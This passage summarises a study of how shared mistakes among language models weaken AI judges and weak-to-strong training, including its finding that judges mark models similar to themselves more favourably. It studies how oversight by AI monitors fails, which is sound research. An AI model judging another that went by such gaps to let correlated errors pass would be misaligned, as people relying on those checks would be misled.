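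Several of these methods use AI models as judges, because people are slow and expensive. A judge gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Suppose the model and the judge would each get 10% of a set of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about 1% of the questions. If they are wrong on exactly the same questions, the judge may accept all of the model's mistakes. Protein designers have a similar problem when the program that filters their designs was trained on the same natural proteins as the program that made them.

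In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models share mistakes. They adapted error consistency to count two models as similar only if they give the same wrong answer, and to include the probabilities behind each answer. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

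Similarity between models also reduces the benefit of weak-to-strong training. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more when their supervisors made different mistakes from their own. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, the students 82.5%, and models trained on correct answers 86.3%, so the students closed 46% of the gap between the other two. The students evidently learned from their supervisors as well as drawing on what they already knew, since they were right in 42% of the cases where the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct answers was wrong.

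Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across different developers. They measured only multiple-choice answers and could not establish what causes the trend. If the trend continues, adding AI judges will help less as models improve, because the judges will increasingly miss the same errors.
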